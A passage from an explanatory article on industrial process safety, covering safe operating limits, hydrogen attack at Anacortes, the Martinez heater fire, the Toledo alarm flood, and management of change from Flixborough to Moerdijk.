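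Such gaps can arise because some dangerous conditions, such as an overfilled tower, do no gradual damage to metal. At a 2015 industry session, published as AFPM's *How have you developed integrity operating windows (IOWs)*, Adrian Skipper of Phillips 66 asked about another such condition, a very high liquid level in a flare drum, the vessel that catches liquid on its way to the flare. His company had recently noticed that its vocabulary might not cover this case. It matters little which list includes such a limit, as long as one does.

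### Where the numbers come from

North West Redwater's engineers began with the design-stage hazard studies, in which a team works through the ways a process could go wrong and the safeguards against each. For each release that could seriously hurt people, they looked for the limit attached to the main safeguard. They also considered advice from the companies that license the processes, operating experience and industry practice. This gave 645 limits across five areas of the refinery, from 74 for the light-ends units to 181 for the unit that cracks the heaviest oil. The lists were generally longer than the company expected.

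Most of these limits are set at the pressure where a relief valve opens, the threshold of an automatic trip, or an alarm that requires the operator to act. The critical limit can therefore equal the trip threshold, which leaves fewer separate levels in practice than on paper. Some of the limits also had no earlier alarm in the control system.

Valero, a US refiner, bases its IOWs on the damage that could occur. Its representative at the 2015 session, Patel, described a team that includes an inspector, metallurgists, operations staff and the supplier of treatment chemicals. The team studies the design, the metals, the expected operating conditions and the inspection history, and lists the ways each part of the unit could corrode or crack. For each kind of damage, it identifies the variables that affect it, then sets targets and limits for them.

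The method works only if the team knows about a kind of damage and judges it possible under the conditions it has been told to expect. Those conditions may be out of date. Danis writes in CEP that most refineries and many of their units run well beyond their design lives, and that many units also have higher throughputs and different feeds than they were designed for.

### How much margin to leave

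A trip stops production and forces a risky restart, so operators should have a chance to correct the problem first. Suppose that a trip acts at 430 °C, the temperature could rise by 2 °C a minute, and the operator needs 13 minutes to notice, diagnose and fix the cause. The thermometer may read up to 2 °C low. The latest useful warning is then at

*trip point − (rate of rise × time needed) − instrument error = 430 − (2 × 13) − 2 = 402 °C*

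Engineers usually know the trip point and the instrument error fairly well. They are less sure how fast the temperature will rise, because that depends on what has gone wrong, and nobody can list every fault with a partial model. If the temperature rises at 4 °C a minute instead, a warning at 402 °C leaves as little as six and a half minutes. To keep the full 13 minutes, the warning would have to come at 376 °C, which may be within the plant's normal operating range. The engineers would then have to make the response faster, automate it or run the process cooler.

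The same calculation gives the margin between the trip point and the equipment's design limit, with the shutdown time replacing the operator's response time. All of this assumes that the design limit is set correctly, and at Anacortes it effectively was not.

### The Nelson curve and the Anacortes explosion

Tesoro's Anacortes refinery used two banks of three heat exchangers to warm hydrogen and naphtha, a light oil used to make gasoline, on their way to a reactor. Deposits built up inside the exchangers, so about every six months the crew shut down one bank for cleaning while the other kept running. The exchangers often leaked during restarts and occasionally caught fire. The procedure called for one outside operator, but the valves were hard to turn and people had to control leaks with steam hoses. On the night of 1 April 2010, a supervisor and five more operators went to help. At 12:30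 a.m., while they were restarting one bank, exchanger E in the other bank split along its welds. Hydrogen and naphtha at more than 500 °F caught fire, killing all seven workers, according to the CSB's *Catastrophic Rupture of Heat Exchanger (Seven Fatalities)* (2014).

The CSB found no sign that the exchanger had exceeded its design temperature or pressure. The temperature in the running bank had risen by about 75 °F in three minutes, much as it had in earlier startups, but the steel had become too weak to withstand it.

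The cause was high-temperature hydrogen attack. Hydrogen molecules split at the surface of hot steel, and the single atoms pass into the metal, where they react with carbon to form methane. Methane molecules are too large to get out, so the pressure rises and opens tiny fissures, which join up into cracks. The damage in exchanger E was all close to its welds, which the manufacturer had not heat-treated to relieve the stresses left by welding. Exchanger B, its twin in the other bank, had not burst, but one of its cracks ran more than halfway round the shell and over a third of the way through the wall.

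Engineers predict hydrogen attack with the Nelson curves. Each curve is a line for one type of steel on a chart of temperature against hydrogen partial pressure, the part of the total pressure due to hydrogen. Attack is possible when a vessel operates above the line for its steel, and is predicted not to occur below it. George Nelson drew the first curves in 1949 from the industry's experience. API has published them since 1970 in API RP 941, and has moved them as companies reported new failures. After Nelson died, nobody could find his original data.

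An industry can draw such a boundary without a quantitative theory of the damage, and API acknowledges in its technical report on the curves that it has none. API places the line below the failures it has heard about, so an area of the chart may look safe only because nobody has run equipment there for long enough, inspected it, or told API about a failure. The chart also leaves out stress, the type of weld and the years in service, all of which affect the damage. API's reporting form has room for average and maximum temperatures but only one value of hydrogen partial pressure, although temperature and pressure can both vary widely over a vessel's life.

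Tesoro also didn't know where its exchangers fell on the chart. Its procedure required staff to record the actual temperature and hydrogen pressure of any equipment within 25 °F or 25 pounds per square inch of the curve, and to inspect that equipment for hydrogen attack. But exchangers B and E had no thermometers of their own, so staff could not tell whether the rule applied to these exchangers.

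Specialists reviewed the unit for corrosion and similar damage in 1990, 1999, 2003 and 2008, mostly using design figures instead of measurements. In the design, hot gas entered these exchangers at 504 °F and left at 405 °F, with a hydrogen partial pressure of 291. For the 2008 review, Tesoro's engineers supplied even lower figures of 500 °F, 350 °F and 240. Nobody allowed for the deposits, which made the exchangers run hotter between cleanings. The specialists also recorded each time that stainless steel lined the whole shell, when it lined only the hottest of four sections.

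The CSB later estimated the real conditions by computer simulation. The hottest section had sometimes run above the curve for carbon steel, but it was undamaged, probably because of its stainless lining. The unlined steel that cracked had run below the curve, only slightly at the hottest damaged weld and by as much as 120 °F in the coolest damaged area.

Thermometers might therefore have helped without solving the problem. They would probably have shown that the hottest section was above the curve, and Tesoro's procedure would then have required an inspection. But inspectors can easily miss hydrogen attack, especially in its early stages. At the welds that failed, even a perfect measurement would have been below the curve, where the industry considered operation safe.

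### The dispute over the curve

In 2014 the US Chemical Safety Board recommended that the American Petroleum Institute (API) prohibit carbon steel wherever the temperature exceeds 400 °F and the hydrogen partial pressure exceeds 50 pounds per square inch absolute. It also recommended that API require companies to verify actual operating conditions and use more resistant steels wherever feasible. API's guidance at the time used "should" 27 times and "shall", which marks a requirement, once.

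API objected in comments on the draft report, and the CSB published these with its replies. API argued that it was wrong to call the curve inaccurate, because carbon steel had been in use for countless hours since 1970 with relatively few incidents. It also considered the CSB's simulation highly sensitive to its assumptions and the number of cases small. The CSB had cited at least eight recent refinery incidents below the curve as hydrogen attack, but API was still studying whether that was the cause. API preferred requirements that left room for engineering judgement, because refineries vary and a single rule could make some less safe.

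The CSB replied that a long record of success was no reason to leave the curve unchanged. Stress in steel is much harder to measure than temperature or pressure, so the CSB thought API should draw the curve as if stress were high.

API revised the curve in 2016. According to a safety alert from the CSB, the new edition reported 13 more failures below the old line for carbon steel. API published two lines, one for carbon steel with heat-treated welds and a lower one for carbon steel with welds that were not heat-treated. It placed the lower line below those 13 failures, but some of the conditions the CSB had estimated for Anacortes were still on the safe side of it.

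API pointed out that the industry keeps equipment 50 °F below the curve as a design margin. The CSB replied in its *Recommendations Status Change Summary* that API's document did not state that figure. It added that a design margin applies to new equipment, whereas hydrogen attack takes years and mostly threatens old equipment. The CSB closed its recommendation as "Unacceptable Action" in July 2016.

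The 13 failures show that the old line was too high, at least for welds without heat treatment. It is harder to judge whether the new line is low enough, because the main evidence against it is a simulation of temperatures that nobody measured. The simulation had to assume how the deposits were distributed, so the figure of 120 °F is uncertain.

Even so, the CSB's stricter limit seems the better default for an old vessel with an unknown temperature history, since a mistake can kill people and the alternative is to buy better steel. The industry has not fully accepted this limit. Tesoro's replacement exchangers use more resistant steels where the risk is highest, but some of their carbon-steel parts are still designed to run above 400 °F.

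### Martinez: no rule for when to stop

The CSB's *Fired Heater Tube Rupture and Fire at Marathon Martinez Renewables Facility* (2025) describes a November 2023 accident at a refinery that Marathon had converted to make diesel from fats and vegetable oils. One of the converted units was starting up for the first time. Its gas-fired heater had new tubes, which had a design temperature of 1,120 °F and had been in service for less than two weeks.

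Someone had left open a valve that should have been closed, so most of the diesel meant for the heater tubes bypassed them. The diesel left the main line after the flow meter, so the meter still showed enough flow and the automatic low-flow shutdown didn't act. Cover plates also blocked the air to two of the four lit burners, and some of their fuel probably rose unburnt and caught fire among the upper tubes.

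Around 11:30 p.m. on 18 November, temperatures in the upper tubes passed their alarm setting of 790 °F. Following Marathon's procedures, operators troubleshot by adjusting the flow, the air and the burners. They sent more diesel to the heater, which would normally cool the tubes, but the extra diesel also bypassed the heater. In terms of the earlier feedback calculation, the gain *K* from diesel flow to tube temperature had fallen almost to zero, and no instrument in the control room showed this.

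By 11:45 the lower tubes had passed their own alarm setting of 1,100 °F. By 12:20 a.m. two readings were above 1,700 °F. The crew then had a field operator turn off individual burners, which he could do only by standing next to the heater. A tube burst at 12:21, and the fire gave him third-degree burns over more than 80 percent of his body. It also caused about $350 million in damage and shut the unit for roughly a year.

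The crew could have shut the heater down from the control room at any point. They told the CSB that they kept troubleshooting because no alarm had gone off for a "Not-to-Exceed" limit, Marathon's term for a safe operating limit. Marathon had set no such limit for the temperature of the tube metal. The fluid leaving the tubes had a limit of 1,100 °F, which it never reached. API advises against relying on the fluid's outlet temperature to detect a loss of flow.

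Marathon's company standard does show how engineers can derive a tube alarm from design data. It takes the lowest of three temperatures:

- the temperature at which the tubes would have 100,000 hours of life left, which was 1,108 °F
- the highest temperature that the steel's allowable stress permits, which was 1,120 °F
- 100 °F above the hottest that designers expected the tubes to run, which was 880 °F for the lower tubes and 815 °F for the upper ones

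The alarm on the lower tubes should therefore have been set at 880 °F instead of 1,100 °F. The upper-tube alarm, set at 790 °F, was slightly stricter than the standard required. It sounded about 50 minutes before the tube burst but only prompted more troubleshooting, so a better alarm setting would not have been enough.

API recommends two alarm levels for tube metal temperature, one for long-term wear and one that requires immediate action, such as a shutdown. An immediate-action alarm set at the design temperature would probably have given the crew about half an hour before the burst at 12:21, because some of the upper tubes had passed 1,100 °F by 11:45. Marathon expects operators to respond to its most urgent alarms within five minutes, and the upper tubes were heating by an average of roughly 18 °F a minute, so the crew would have needed an alarm at about 1,030 °F to act before the tubes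 passed their design temperature.

After the fire, Marathon lowered the temperature limit for fluid leaving the heater from 1,100 °F to 850 °F. The CSB estimated that an alarm at the new limit would have sounded less than two minutes before the burst. When the CSB published its report in March 2025, Marathon still had no Not-to-Exceed limit for the temperature of the tube metal. The CSB recommended adding an alarm for that temperature, with instructions on when to stop troubleshooting and move people away from the heater.

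An earlier warning came during a first startup attempt on 11 November, when some tube readings reached about 900 °F. The same valve had probably been open then too. Control-room staff asked for an infrared scan to check the readings, but a supervisor misunderstood and scanned the outside of the heater, which was 300 to 400 °F cooler than the readings. Technical staff found no cause in the process data and concluded that the sensors might have failed, but nobody followed up.

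### What makes a limit usable

A limit needs a measured variable, and measuring it can take extra work. Danis notes in Chemical Engineering Progress that a plant may need new sampling points and more laboratory tests before it can use its integrity operating windows (IOWs). Some refiners take at least 12 samples to establish what is normal. Danis warns against cutting tests to save money without considering the cost of an unplanned shutdown. For hydrogen attack, engineers also have to calculate the hydrogen partial pressure, because no instrument measures it directly. Limits must also cover every operating mode. ExxonMobil's cracker at Torrance had none for the standby mode it was in before its 2015 explosion.

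The action has to be decided in advance because a crew in trouble can always find something else to adjust. Operators also need to know that managers will support them if they take it. At the 2015 session run by AFPM, a refiners' trade association, Burton, of the refiner Motiva, said that the company's culture should empower operators to slow or shut down a plant that leaves its safe window. One difficulty Inter Pipeline lists is getting operations staff to shut down, or move to a safer state, and stay there until they have formal approval to restart.

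Limits also need review when the evidence changes. Danis recommends checking them after every turnaround, a long planned shutdown in which inspectors can open the equipment. If they find unexpected damage, the plant may need a new limit or a tighter one. If they find none, he advises caution about dropping a limit. This caution makes sense because the limit may have prevented the damage. North West Redwater Partnership records every confirmed breach of a safe operating limit as an incident and requires a formal change review before anyone changes a limit. After two years of operation, it decided that all the limits needed rechecking.

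At Anacortes, the refinery's owners missed several chances for such a review. In 1995 Shell, which then owned the refinery, studied the hazards of process changes that could raise the hydrogen pressure in the exchangers, but did not consider hydrogen attack. Tesoro's hazard study of February 2010, less than two months before the explosion, did not identify hydrogen attack as a danger to the shells that were later found to be cracked. The industry's shared curve also depends on companies reporting what they find, and according to the CSB, Tesoro did not formally report the Anacortes failure to API.

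## What makes an alarm useful, and why do alarm systems fail in emergencies?

An alarm is a signal that requires an operator to act within a limited time. It works only if the operator notices it, knows what to do and still has time to do it. At Martinez, the first tube alarm sounded about 50 minutes before the tube burst, but the crew had no instruction to stop. At the BP-Husky refinery near Toledo, Ohio, in 2022, the crew received so many alarms that nobody acted on the most informative one, and two workers died.

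### Choosing alarms

Modern control software makes it easy to add alarms, so a plant can collect thousands unless someone decides which ones it needs. Engineers call this review alarm rationalisation. According to the International Society of Automation (ISA, 2016), a professional body that writes standards for control systems, a team compares each existing or proposed alarm with criteria the plant has already written down. If the alarm meets them, the team records its setting, cause and consequence, and the action the operator should take, and then gives it a priority.

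For a high level in a drum, the cause might be a blocked outlet, the consequence might be an overflow, and the action might be to close the feed valve. A signal shouldn't be an alarm if nobody can name an action, or if the operator would only pass the news to someone else. The CSB's *Fatal Naphtha Release and Fire at BP-Husky Toledo Refinery* (2024), which draws on ISA's standard, notes that a plant can send such messages through another system.

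Priority determines which alarms an operator notices first, usually through colour or a different tone. It doesn't reduce the number of alarms, so it helps less as the number grows.

### Repeated and irrelevant alarms

A single problem can set off the same alarm many times. Suppose that a drum has a high-level alarm at 80 percent and that the liquid is sloshing around that level. Without any correction, the alarm sounds every time the reading goes above 80 and clears every time it drops below. A deadband is a range that the reading must cross before the alarm can clear. With a deadband of three points, the alarm still sounds above 80 but clears only below 77:

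| Time | Reading | No deadband | Deadband of 3 points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 78% | off | off |
| 10 s | 81% | first alarm | first alarm |
| 20 s | 79% | clears | stays on |
| 30 s | 82% | second alarm | stays on |
| 40 s | 79% | clears | stays on |
| 50 s | 81% | third alarm | stays on |
| 60 s | 78% | clears | stays on |
| 70 s | 81% | fourth alarm | stays on |
| 80 s | 76% | clears | clears |

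Engineers can also add time delays. An off-delay keeps an alarm on until the reading has been normal for a set period. With an off-delay of 15 seconds, these readings would again produce one alarm, because only the last dip below 80 lasts that long. An on-delay keeps the alarm from sounding until the reading has been abnormal for a set period. An on-delay of 15 seconds would produce no alarm here, since the reading never stays above 80 that long.

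An on-delay also postpones the warning of a real problem. One drum at Toledo went from 65 to 89 percent full in less than two minutes, so a one-minute delay would have used up more than half of that time. Deadbands and off-delays don't delay the warning, although a very wide deadband keeps an alarm on after the problem has gone.

Shelving lets an operator hide an alarm for a set time, usually because they already know about it and it keeps sounding. The software then brings it back. At Toledo, operators could shelve some alarms for up to 12 hours, others for shorter periods and some not at all.

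Other methods deal with alarms that are correct but irrelevant. When a unit shuts down, for instance, its low-flow alarms sound even though the operator already knows there is no flow. State-based alarming changes the settings or priority of alarms, or suppresses them, according to what the equipment is doing. Alarm software can also replace alarms from several related sensors with a single common alarm. Both methods depend on engineers working out beforehand which alarms will be irrelevant in which conditions, and on the software recording the plant's state correctly.

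### How many alarms an operator can handle

Much of the guidance on alarm numbers was written after an explosion and fires at Texaco's refinery at Milford Haven, Wales, on 24 July 1994. The UK's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) investigated and reported in *The explosion and fires at the Texaco Refinery, Milford Haven* that the control system showed a valve as open when it was shut, and that the screens did not give the operators an overview of the process. Too many alarms made the operators' response less effective, and they tried to keep the unit running when they should have shut it down.

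Five years later the Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association (EEMUA), set up by companies that own and run industrial plants, published the first edition of its alarm guide, EEMUA 191. ISA's standard, ISA-18.2, followed in 2009. According to ISA, an international version, IEC 62682, came out in 2014 and became the starting point for ISA's 2016 edition. IEC published the second edition of the international standard, *Management of alarm systems for the process industries*, in 2022.

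These guides and several others define an alarm flood as more than 10 alarms in 10 minutes. ISA-18.2 recommends that a system spend less than about 1 percent of its time in flood, measured over at least 30 days. EEMUA 191 describes 20 to 100 alarms in 10 minutes after a major upset as hard to cope with. It calls more than 100 "definitely excessive" and says the operator will very likely stop using the alarm system. The Abnormal Situation Management Consortium, an industry group, recommends an assessment whenever the peak exceeds 50 alarms in 10 minutes.

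A threshold of 10 alarms in 10 minutes allows one minute for each. If an operator needs that minute to read an alarm, work out its cause and respond, then at 50 alarms per 10 minutes, 40 are still waiting when the next 50 start to arrive. The actual limit depends on the operator and the alarms. The CSB notes that the number of alarms that makes a flood can vary by process, site, position and individual, so 10 is best read as a common convention.

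### The fire at Toledo

BP operated the refinery, in Oregon, Ohio, just east of Toledo, and owned it jointly with Husky. On 20 September 2022, a series of upsets there lasted from the early morning until a fire at 6:46 p.m.

The first upset began the evening before, in a drum that collects naphtha and water from the top of the crude-oil distillation tower. The refinery had replaced the drum's water-level instrument during maintenance that summer. Nobody had told the operators that water would now spill into the naphtha outlet at a reading of 69 percent, rather than 100 percent as with the old instrument. Water got into the naphtha and disturbed the units downstream.

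At about 3:20 a.m. a pressure surge opened a relief valve on the naphtha hydrotreater, the unit that removes sulphur from naphtha. After 7 a.m. a second relief valve began to open and close so violently that it shook the piping. An outside operator radioed, "I don't know how much longer this pipe can take this." About 25 minutes later, at 8:12, a fitting broke off. More than 60,000 pounds of naphtha escaped but did not catch fire, and the crew shut the hydrotreater down.

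This meant that naphtha from the crude tower could go only to a storage area. The valve on that line could pass the normal flow but not the extra flow during an upset. The crew had also bypassed a neighbouring unit, the coker gas plant, because its naphtha had nowhere to go. But they left both the bypass line and the gas inlet to the plant's main tower open, so liquid could run from that tower through the bypass into the fuel gas mix drum, which supplies gas to the refinery's furnaces and boilers.

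The crude tower was unstable for the rest of the day. Its high-pressure alarm stayed on for roughly eight hours, and the pressure passed the lowest relief-valve setting 11 times during the day shift. Between about 3 and 4 p.m., managers and engineers discussed shutting the unit down or putting it into circulation, which keeps oil moving through the tower without fresh feed, but decided to do neither. One of them summarised the meeting in an email but never sent it, and the night shift's handover notes did not mention these options.

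At 4:56 p.m. a night-shift board operator began cutting light crude oil from the tower's feed to reduce naphtha, since light crude gives more of it than heavy crude. A pump automatically replaced the light crude with heavy crude. The sudden change reached the tower about 40 minutes later and did the opposite of what the operator wanted. Temperatures rose, a surge of vapour went up the tower, and the overhead drum began to fill.

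If the drum overflowed, liquid could reach a compressor and shut down another unit. The board operators had no written instructions for this. At 5:41 they opened the valve from the drum to the bypassed gas plant, planning to store the naphtha there. They didn't know that the day shift had closed the outlet at the bottom of the gas plant's tower, which made the tower fill faster.

The tower's two high-level alarms sounded at 5:53, and a board operator shelved both at 6:06. At 6:09, naphtha began flowing through the bypass into the fuel gas mix drum. The drum's first high-level alarms sounded at 6:10 and a more urgent one at 6:15. A board operator radioed the outside crew at 6:16. By 6:20 the drum had overflowed and a furnace was giving off black smoke.

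The board operator asked the outside crew to drain the drum as fast as they could. They believed it contained a solution of water and amine, a chemical that refineries use to clean gas. Once the normal drains were open, two of the four people at the drum left to check other equipment, while the brothers Ben and Max Morrissey stayed. The brothers opened small valves that emptied onto the ground and then unbolted the cover from a larger one. Naphtha vapour reached a source of ignition, probably the crude unit's furnace, and the fire killed both men. At 7:04 p.m. a board operator realised where the naphtha was coming from and closed the valve.

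### What the alarms showed

The console for these units recorded 3,712 alarms in the 12 hours up to 6:49 p.m., with more than 10 in 68 of the 72 ten-minute periods. During the night shift, the count per period ranged from 24 to 281. One board operator remembered "feeling very overwhelmed" as alarms kept coming in.

Between 5:30 and 6:45 p.m. the console produced 765 alarms from 203 tags (a tag is one named measurement or piece of equipment). Six tags accounted for 47 percent of the alarms. The most frequent alarm was "High Flow from Coker Gas Plant to Fuel Gas Mix Drum", a name that included both the source of the liquid and its destination. At 6:30 it sounded 22 times in one minute. The CSB found no evidence that anyone in the control room acted on it.

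The CSB concluded that deadbands and delays would have made the flood more manageable. They would certainly have helped with this alarm. At one sounding every 2.7 seconds, an off-delay of 10 seconds would probably have merged all 22 into one that stayed on. But the counts also show how much would have remained:

- The 765 alarms came to about 102 per 10 minutes, just over EEMUA's level for excessive.
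- If each of the six busiest tags had sounded only once, about 410 alarms would have been left, or 55 per 10 minutes.
- If every tag had sounded only once, there would still have been 203, or 27 per 10 minutes.

Even without repeated alarms, the operators would still have faced an alarm flood, at a rate that EEMUA calls hard to cope with. To get below 10, the refinery would have needed to remove whole groups of alarms or prevent the upset.

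Removing whole groups of alarms can also be dangerous. State-based alarming is often an obvious way to suppress the alarms of a unit that is out of service, and everyone regarded the gas plant as bypassed. Suppressing its alarms could have hidden the tower's level alarms and the flow alarm, which mattered most in this accident. The refinery's later alarm policy allows suppression after a major event only if it cannot create a hazard. Engineers have to judge that in advance, with only a partial model of how the plant might behave in an unusual arrangement. The night shift coordinator at Toledo, who directed the board operators, said he had never seen the refinery operate the way it did that night.

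Shelving had a similar effect. It is meant for alarms that the operator has understood. The operators knew they were sending naphtha to the gas plant, but not that the tower was about to overflow into the fuel system. Shelving removed the two level alarms from the active list just before they became most relevant.

One of the fuel gas mix drum's instruments was also misleading. A radar instrument measured the height of the liquid whatever it was. A second instrument measured the difference in pressure between two heights, which depends on the liquid's weight, and its calibration was for amine solution, with a density of 0.998 relative to water. The naphtha had a density of about 0.67. With liquid up to the top of the measured span, the second instrument therefore read

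*100% × 0.67 / 0.998 = 67%*

and went no higher, so its most urgent alarm never sounded. When the outside crew opened a small valve on this instrument to let liquid out, its reading fell to zero, as if the drum were emptying. The drum was still full.

Someone who compared the two instruments could have learned that the liquid was probably naphtha. The refinery has since added an alarm that sounds when their readings differ by more than 10 percent. This helps more than another high-level warning would because it helps the operator identify the problem. A display of what enters and leaves each unit might also have shown where the naphtha was coming from. The CSB had recommended such a display to BP after Texas City.

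A gas detector near the drum reached its maximum reading at 6:39, seven minutes before the fire. Its horn sounded outside, but a configuration error had disabled the alarm in the control room. Anyone there could still see the reading if they looked for it.

The fuel gas drum's high-level alarm had the right priority and colour, but the board operator took about six minutes to call the outside crew. The console showed 55 alarms between 6:10 and 6:17, which probably explains much of the delay. The refinery also had no written instructions for a high liquid level in that drum, so the operators drained it, as they usually did, when they should have found the source of the liquid and closed the valve. A thorough alarm rationalisation might have identified the right action, but reducing the number of alarms would not have done so by itself.

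It is hard to say how much the alarm flood contributed to the deaths. The CSB judged that it did contribute, by overloading the operators and delaying their response to critical alarms. But the operators opened the valve because they lacked a procedure and knew of nowhere else to send the naphtha, and the outside crew misidentified the liquid. A similar overflow had occurred in 2019, when operators closed the valve before naphtha reached the furnaces. The refinery investigated but added no automatic protection against a repeat. In 2016, its designers had also dropped a plan to close that valve automatically when the tower's level was high, so people had to recognise an overflow in time to stop it.

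### Stopping before the flood

Shutting down the unit would have dealt with both the alarms and the upset. Under a policy known as stop-work authority, every employee at Toledo had the right and responsibility to stop unsafe work. Some operating procedures also gave qualified operators full authority to shut a unit down. Several employees told the CSB that they felt able to use this power, and some had used it before.

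On the day of the fire, they used it too late. At 7:48 in the morning, the outside operators asked to bypass the shaking section of pipe. The control room coordinator agreed at 7:55, but by then a leak had blocked access to the bypass valve. At 6:27 in the evening, the night coordinator ordered all fuel to the furnaces shut off, after liquid had already entered them. One board operator had seen the situation as a "normal upset" and thought "we can get this".

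The CSB calls stop-work authority a last resort, because it requires one person to disagree with a group during a stressful event. It asked the refinery's new owner to train people to use this authority, especially during alarm floods, and to give guidance on when a situation has become too difficult to manage.

That guidance could include a rule requiring the crew to put a unit into circulation when alarms exceed a set rate for a set time. Overloaded operators would then not have to judge whether they were overloaded. At Toledo, any reasonable version of the rule would have applied many hours before the night shift arrived. Engineers would have to choose the thresholds carefully, because the rule would sometimes cause unnecessary shutdowns, and restarting is dangerous too.

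### The trouble with monthly averages

The refinery did measure its alarm floods. The CSB obtained these figures for the same console in 2022:

| Period | Share of time in flood | State of the plant |
|---|---|---|
| January | 0.18% | running |
| February | 0.30% | running |
| March | 1.32% | running |
| April | 1.10% | planned shutdown begins |
| May | 0.60% | shut down |
| June | 0.53% | shut down |
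| July | 13.13% | starting up |
| August | 3.94% | partial shutdown and restart |
| 20 September | 68.75% | day of the fire |

The CSB says most months met ISA's target of about 1 percent. Strictly, only four of the eight were below 1 percent, and the plant was shut down in two of those. March and April were slightly above it. July and August were far above it, which fits the general pattern that startups are harder to manage than steady running.

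An alarm system that spends 1 percent of a 30-day month in flood is in flood for 7.2 hours. Operators may cope if those hours are spread over the month in short bursts, but if they all fall in one shift, a single operator faces seven hours of continuous flood while the monthly report still looks acceptable.

Suppose that a month at Toledo had 29 days like the average day in February and one day like 20 September. That month would have spent about 2.6 percent of its time in flood and averaged about 14 alarms an hour. Both figures are better than August's, and August fell in the middle of the three categories on BP's grading scale, "Improving". Monthly averages could therefore look ordinary even when they included a day on which two people died. The same can happen wherever people must respond to individual warnings but managers review an average, including in the monitoring of AI systems.

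Measures of single floods avoid this problem. BP's guidance included one as a secondary measure, which put a console in the worst category if it had more than 50 alarms in any 10 minutes. The Toledo console was above that level for four hours on the day of the fire. ISA-18.2 also recommends analysing how many floods occur, how long each lasts, how many alarms each contains and its peak rate, but it sets no targets for them. The CSB therefore asked ISA in June 2024 to add targets.

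ISA had not published the change by the following spring. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* (2025), ISA said it intended to make the change and supplied a plan and a timetable. The CSB accepted this response in May 2025 but kept the recommendation open. ISA had already announced that its committee was starting work on a third edition of the standard.

The latest published edition still appears to be ISA's *Management of Alarm Systems for the Process Industries* (2016). One standards catalogue lists it as current, but the American National Standards Institute's shop labels it "Historical". Plants that follow this edition have a monthly target but no limit for a single alarm flood.

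The Toledo refinery moved faster. Its new alarm policy of June 2023 added methods for suppressing irrelevant alarms but still judged floods only by the share of the month they took up. After the CSB objected, the refinery adopted EEMUA's guidance for the period after an upset. According to the CSB's *Recommendation Status Change Summary* on the refinery's response, it now measures floods daily as well as monthly, and its control engineers review every time a console passes a set number of alarms in 10 minutes. The refinery also rationalised its alarms, which the CSB credits with a significant improvement on the crude unit's console. The CSB gives no figures for this improvement. The peak alarm rate during the next major upset would be much better evidence than figures from quiet months.

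## How are changes made to a plant whose response cannot be fully predicted?

Engineers with only a partial model of a plant can't calculate everything that a modification will do. Management of change (MOC), a formal review and authorisation before the work starts, gives them a chance to find dangerous effects. Evolutionary operation lets them learn from adjustments small enough to reverse. Review works only if somebody recognises that a change is being made, and in most of the accidents described here people thought they were doing what they had always done.

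### The bypass at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, England, and killed 28 people. Two months earlier, staff had found a crack in one of six reactors in a row, each slightly lower than the one before. They removed the cracked reactor and joined its neighbours with a temporary pipe, which they had drawn only in chalk on the workshop floor. The reactor openings were 28 inches wide, but the builders used 20-inch pipe, with two bends to bridge the difference in height and flexible bellows at each end.

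Staff checked that the pipe could carry the flow and that a straight pipe of that size would hold the pressure, but nobody worked out the forces on a bent pipe between two bellows. At the normal running pressure of nearly nine atmospheres, the contents pushed on each 28-inch end with a force of roughly 35 tonnes. Because the ends were at different heights, the two forces also tended to turn the pipe. The official inquiry concluded that the pipe gave way under these forces and released the vapour that exploded.

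The works engineer had left earlier that year, and the company had not yet replaced him. According to the inquiry, nobody on site had the qualifications and authority to deal with an unusual mechanical problem. The inquiry recommended that companies design, build and test any modification to the same standard as the original plant, and the accident became the classic example used to argue for formal change review.

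### What the US rule requires

In the United States, OSHA (1992), the federal regulator of workplace safety, made such reviews compulsory from 26 May 1992. The rule covers processes with more than a listed quantity of a highly hazardous chemical, or at least 10,000 pounds of flammable gas or liquid, with some exceptions. eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, as in force in August 2026, requires employers to have written procedures for managing changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and facilities. The written procedures must address five matters before any change is made.

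The Toledo refinery's new level instrument, which lowered the reading at which water spilled into the naphtha from 100 to 69 percent, makes a useful example:

| What the review must address | Questions about the Toledo instrument |
|---|---|
| Technical basis | Why replace the old instrument, and what exactly does the new one measure? |
| Effect on safety and health | At what reading does water now spill over, and what does it do downstream? |
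| Changes to operating procedures | Which alarm settings and written limits still assume 100 percent? |
| Time period | Is the instrument permanent or a stopgap? |
| Authorisation | Who has to approve it, and does that person know the units downstream? |

Before the equipment starts up, the employer must then inform and train the operators, maintenance staff and contractors whose work the change affects. The Toledo refinery missed this step. The employer must also update the operating procedures and the process safety information, which is the plant's written record of its chemistry, equipment and safe limits. OSHA notes in its guidance that the people who do later hazard studies and pre-startup reviews depend on this record, so an error in it can mislead them too.

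The pre-startup safety review is a second check, made before hazardous chemicals enter a new or significantly modified plant. For a modified plant, reviewers confirm four things:

- the construction and equipment match the design
- adequate safety, operating, maintenance and emergency procedures are in place
- the modification has met the MOC requirements
- everyone who will operate the process has finished training

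This review compares the plant with its design, so it can catch a valve that someone installed backwards or a procedure that nobody updated, but not an error in the design itself.

The rule specifies what a review must address, but not how deep it must go or how safe a change has to be. Its section on changes still has its 1992 wording. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which regulates many of the same plants to protect the public, uses almost identical wording, reproduced in CustomsMobile's *Management of change*. The EPA added other requirements to its programme in 2024, and is now working on amendments that would bring it closer to OSHA's.

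### Replacement in kind

The rule exempts a replacement in kind, defined as one that "satisfies the design specification". Plants need an exemption like this because review time is limited. If a site replaces 5,000 parts a year and its reviewers have 4,000 hours, they can spend 48 minutes on each replacement. If nine out of ten are exempt, they can spend eight hours on each of the other 500. Reviewing every replacement may therefore leave too little time to review any of them properly, and staff who find the forms pointless have a reason to avoid them. According to OSHA's guidance, operators can also adjust the process without a review as long as they stay within its established limits.

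It is hard to decide whether a replacement part counts as the same as the original. A specification lists only the properties its writer thought important, so it is a partial model of the part. Two valves can have the same size and pressure rating but contain different alloys, which may not matter until the plant processes a more corrosive feed. One engineer might treat any difference in material or internal design as a change, while a busy maintenance department might accept any valve that fits and has the right rating. Both can argue that they are following the definition. A company that relies on an outside AI model faces a similar question when the supplier updates the model.

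### Moerdijk: a catalyst that met its specification

At Shell's plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands, one unit used a catalyst containing copper, chromium and barium to add hydrogen to a chemical. Every three or four years the crew replaced the catalyst pellets, then warmed the reactors by circulating hot ethylbenzene, a flammable liquid that Shell believed would not react with the catalyst. On 3 June 2014 the two reacted during the warming, and a reactor and another vessel exploded. Debris flew 800 metres, and two workers suffered burns and bruises.

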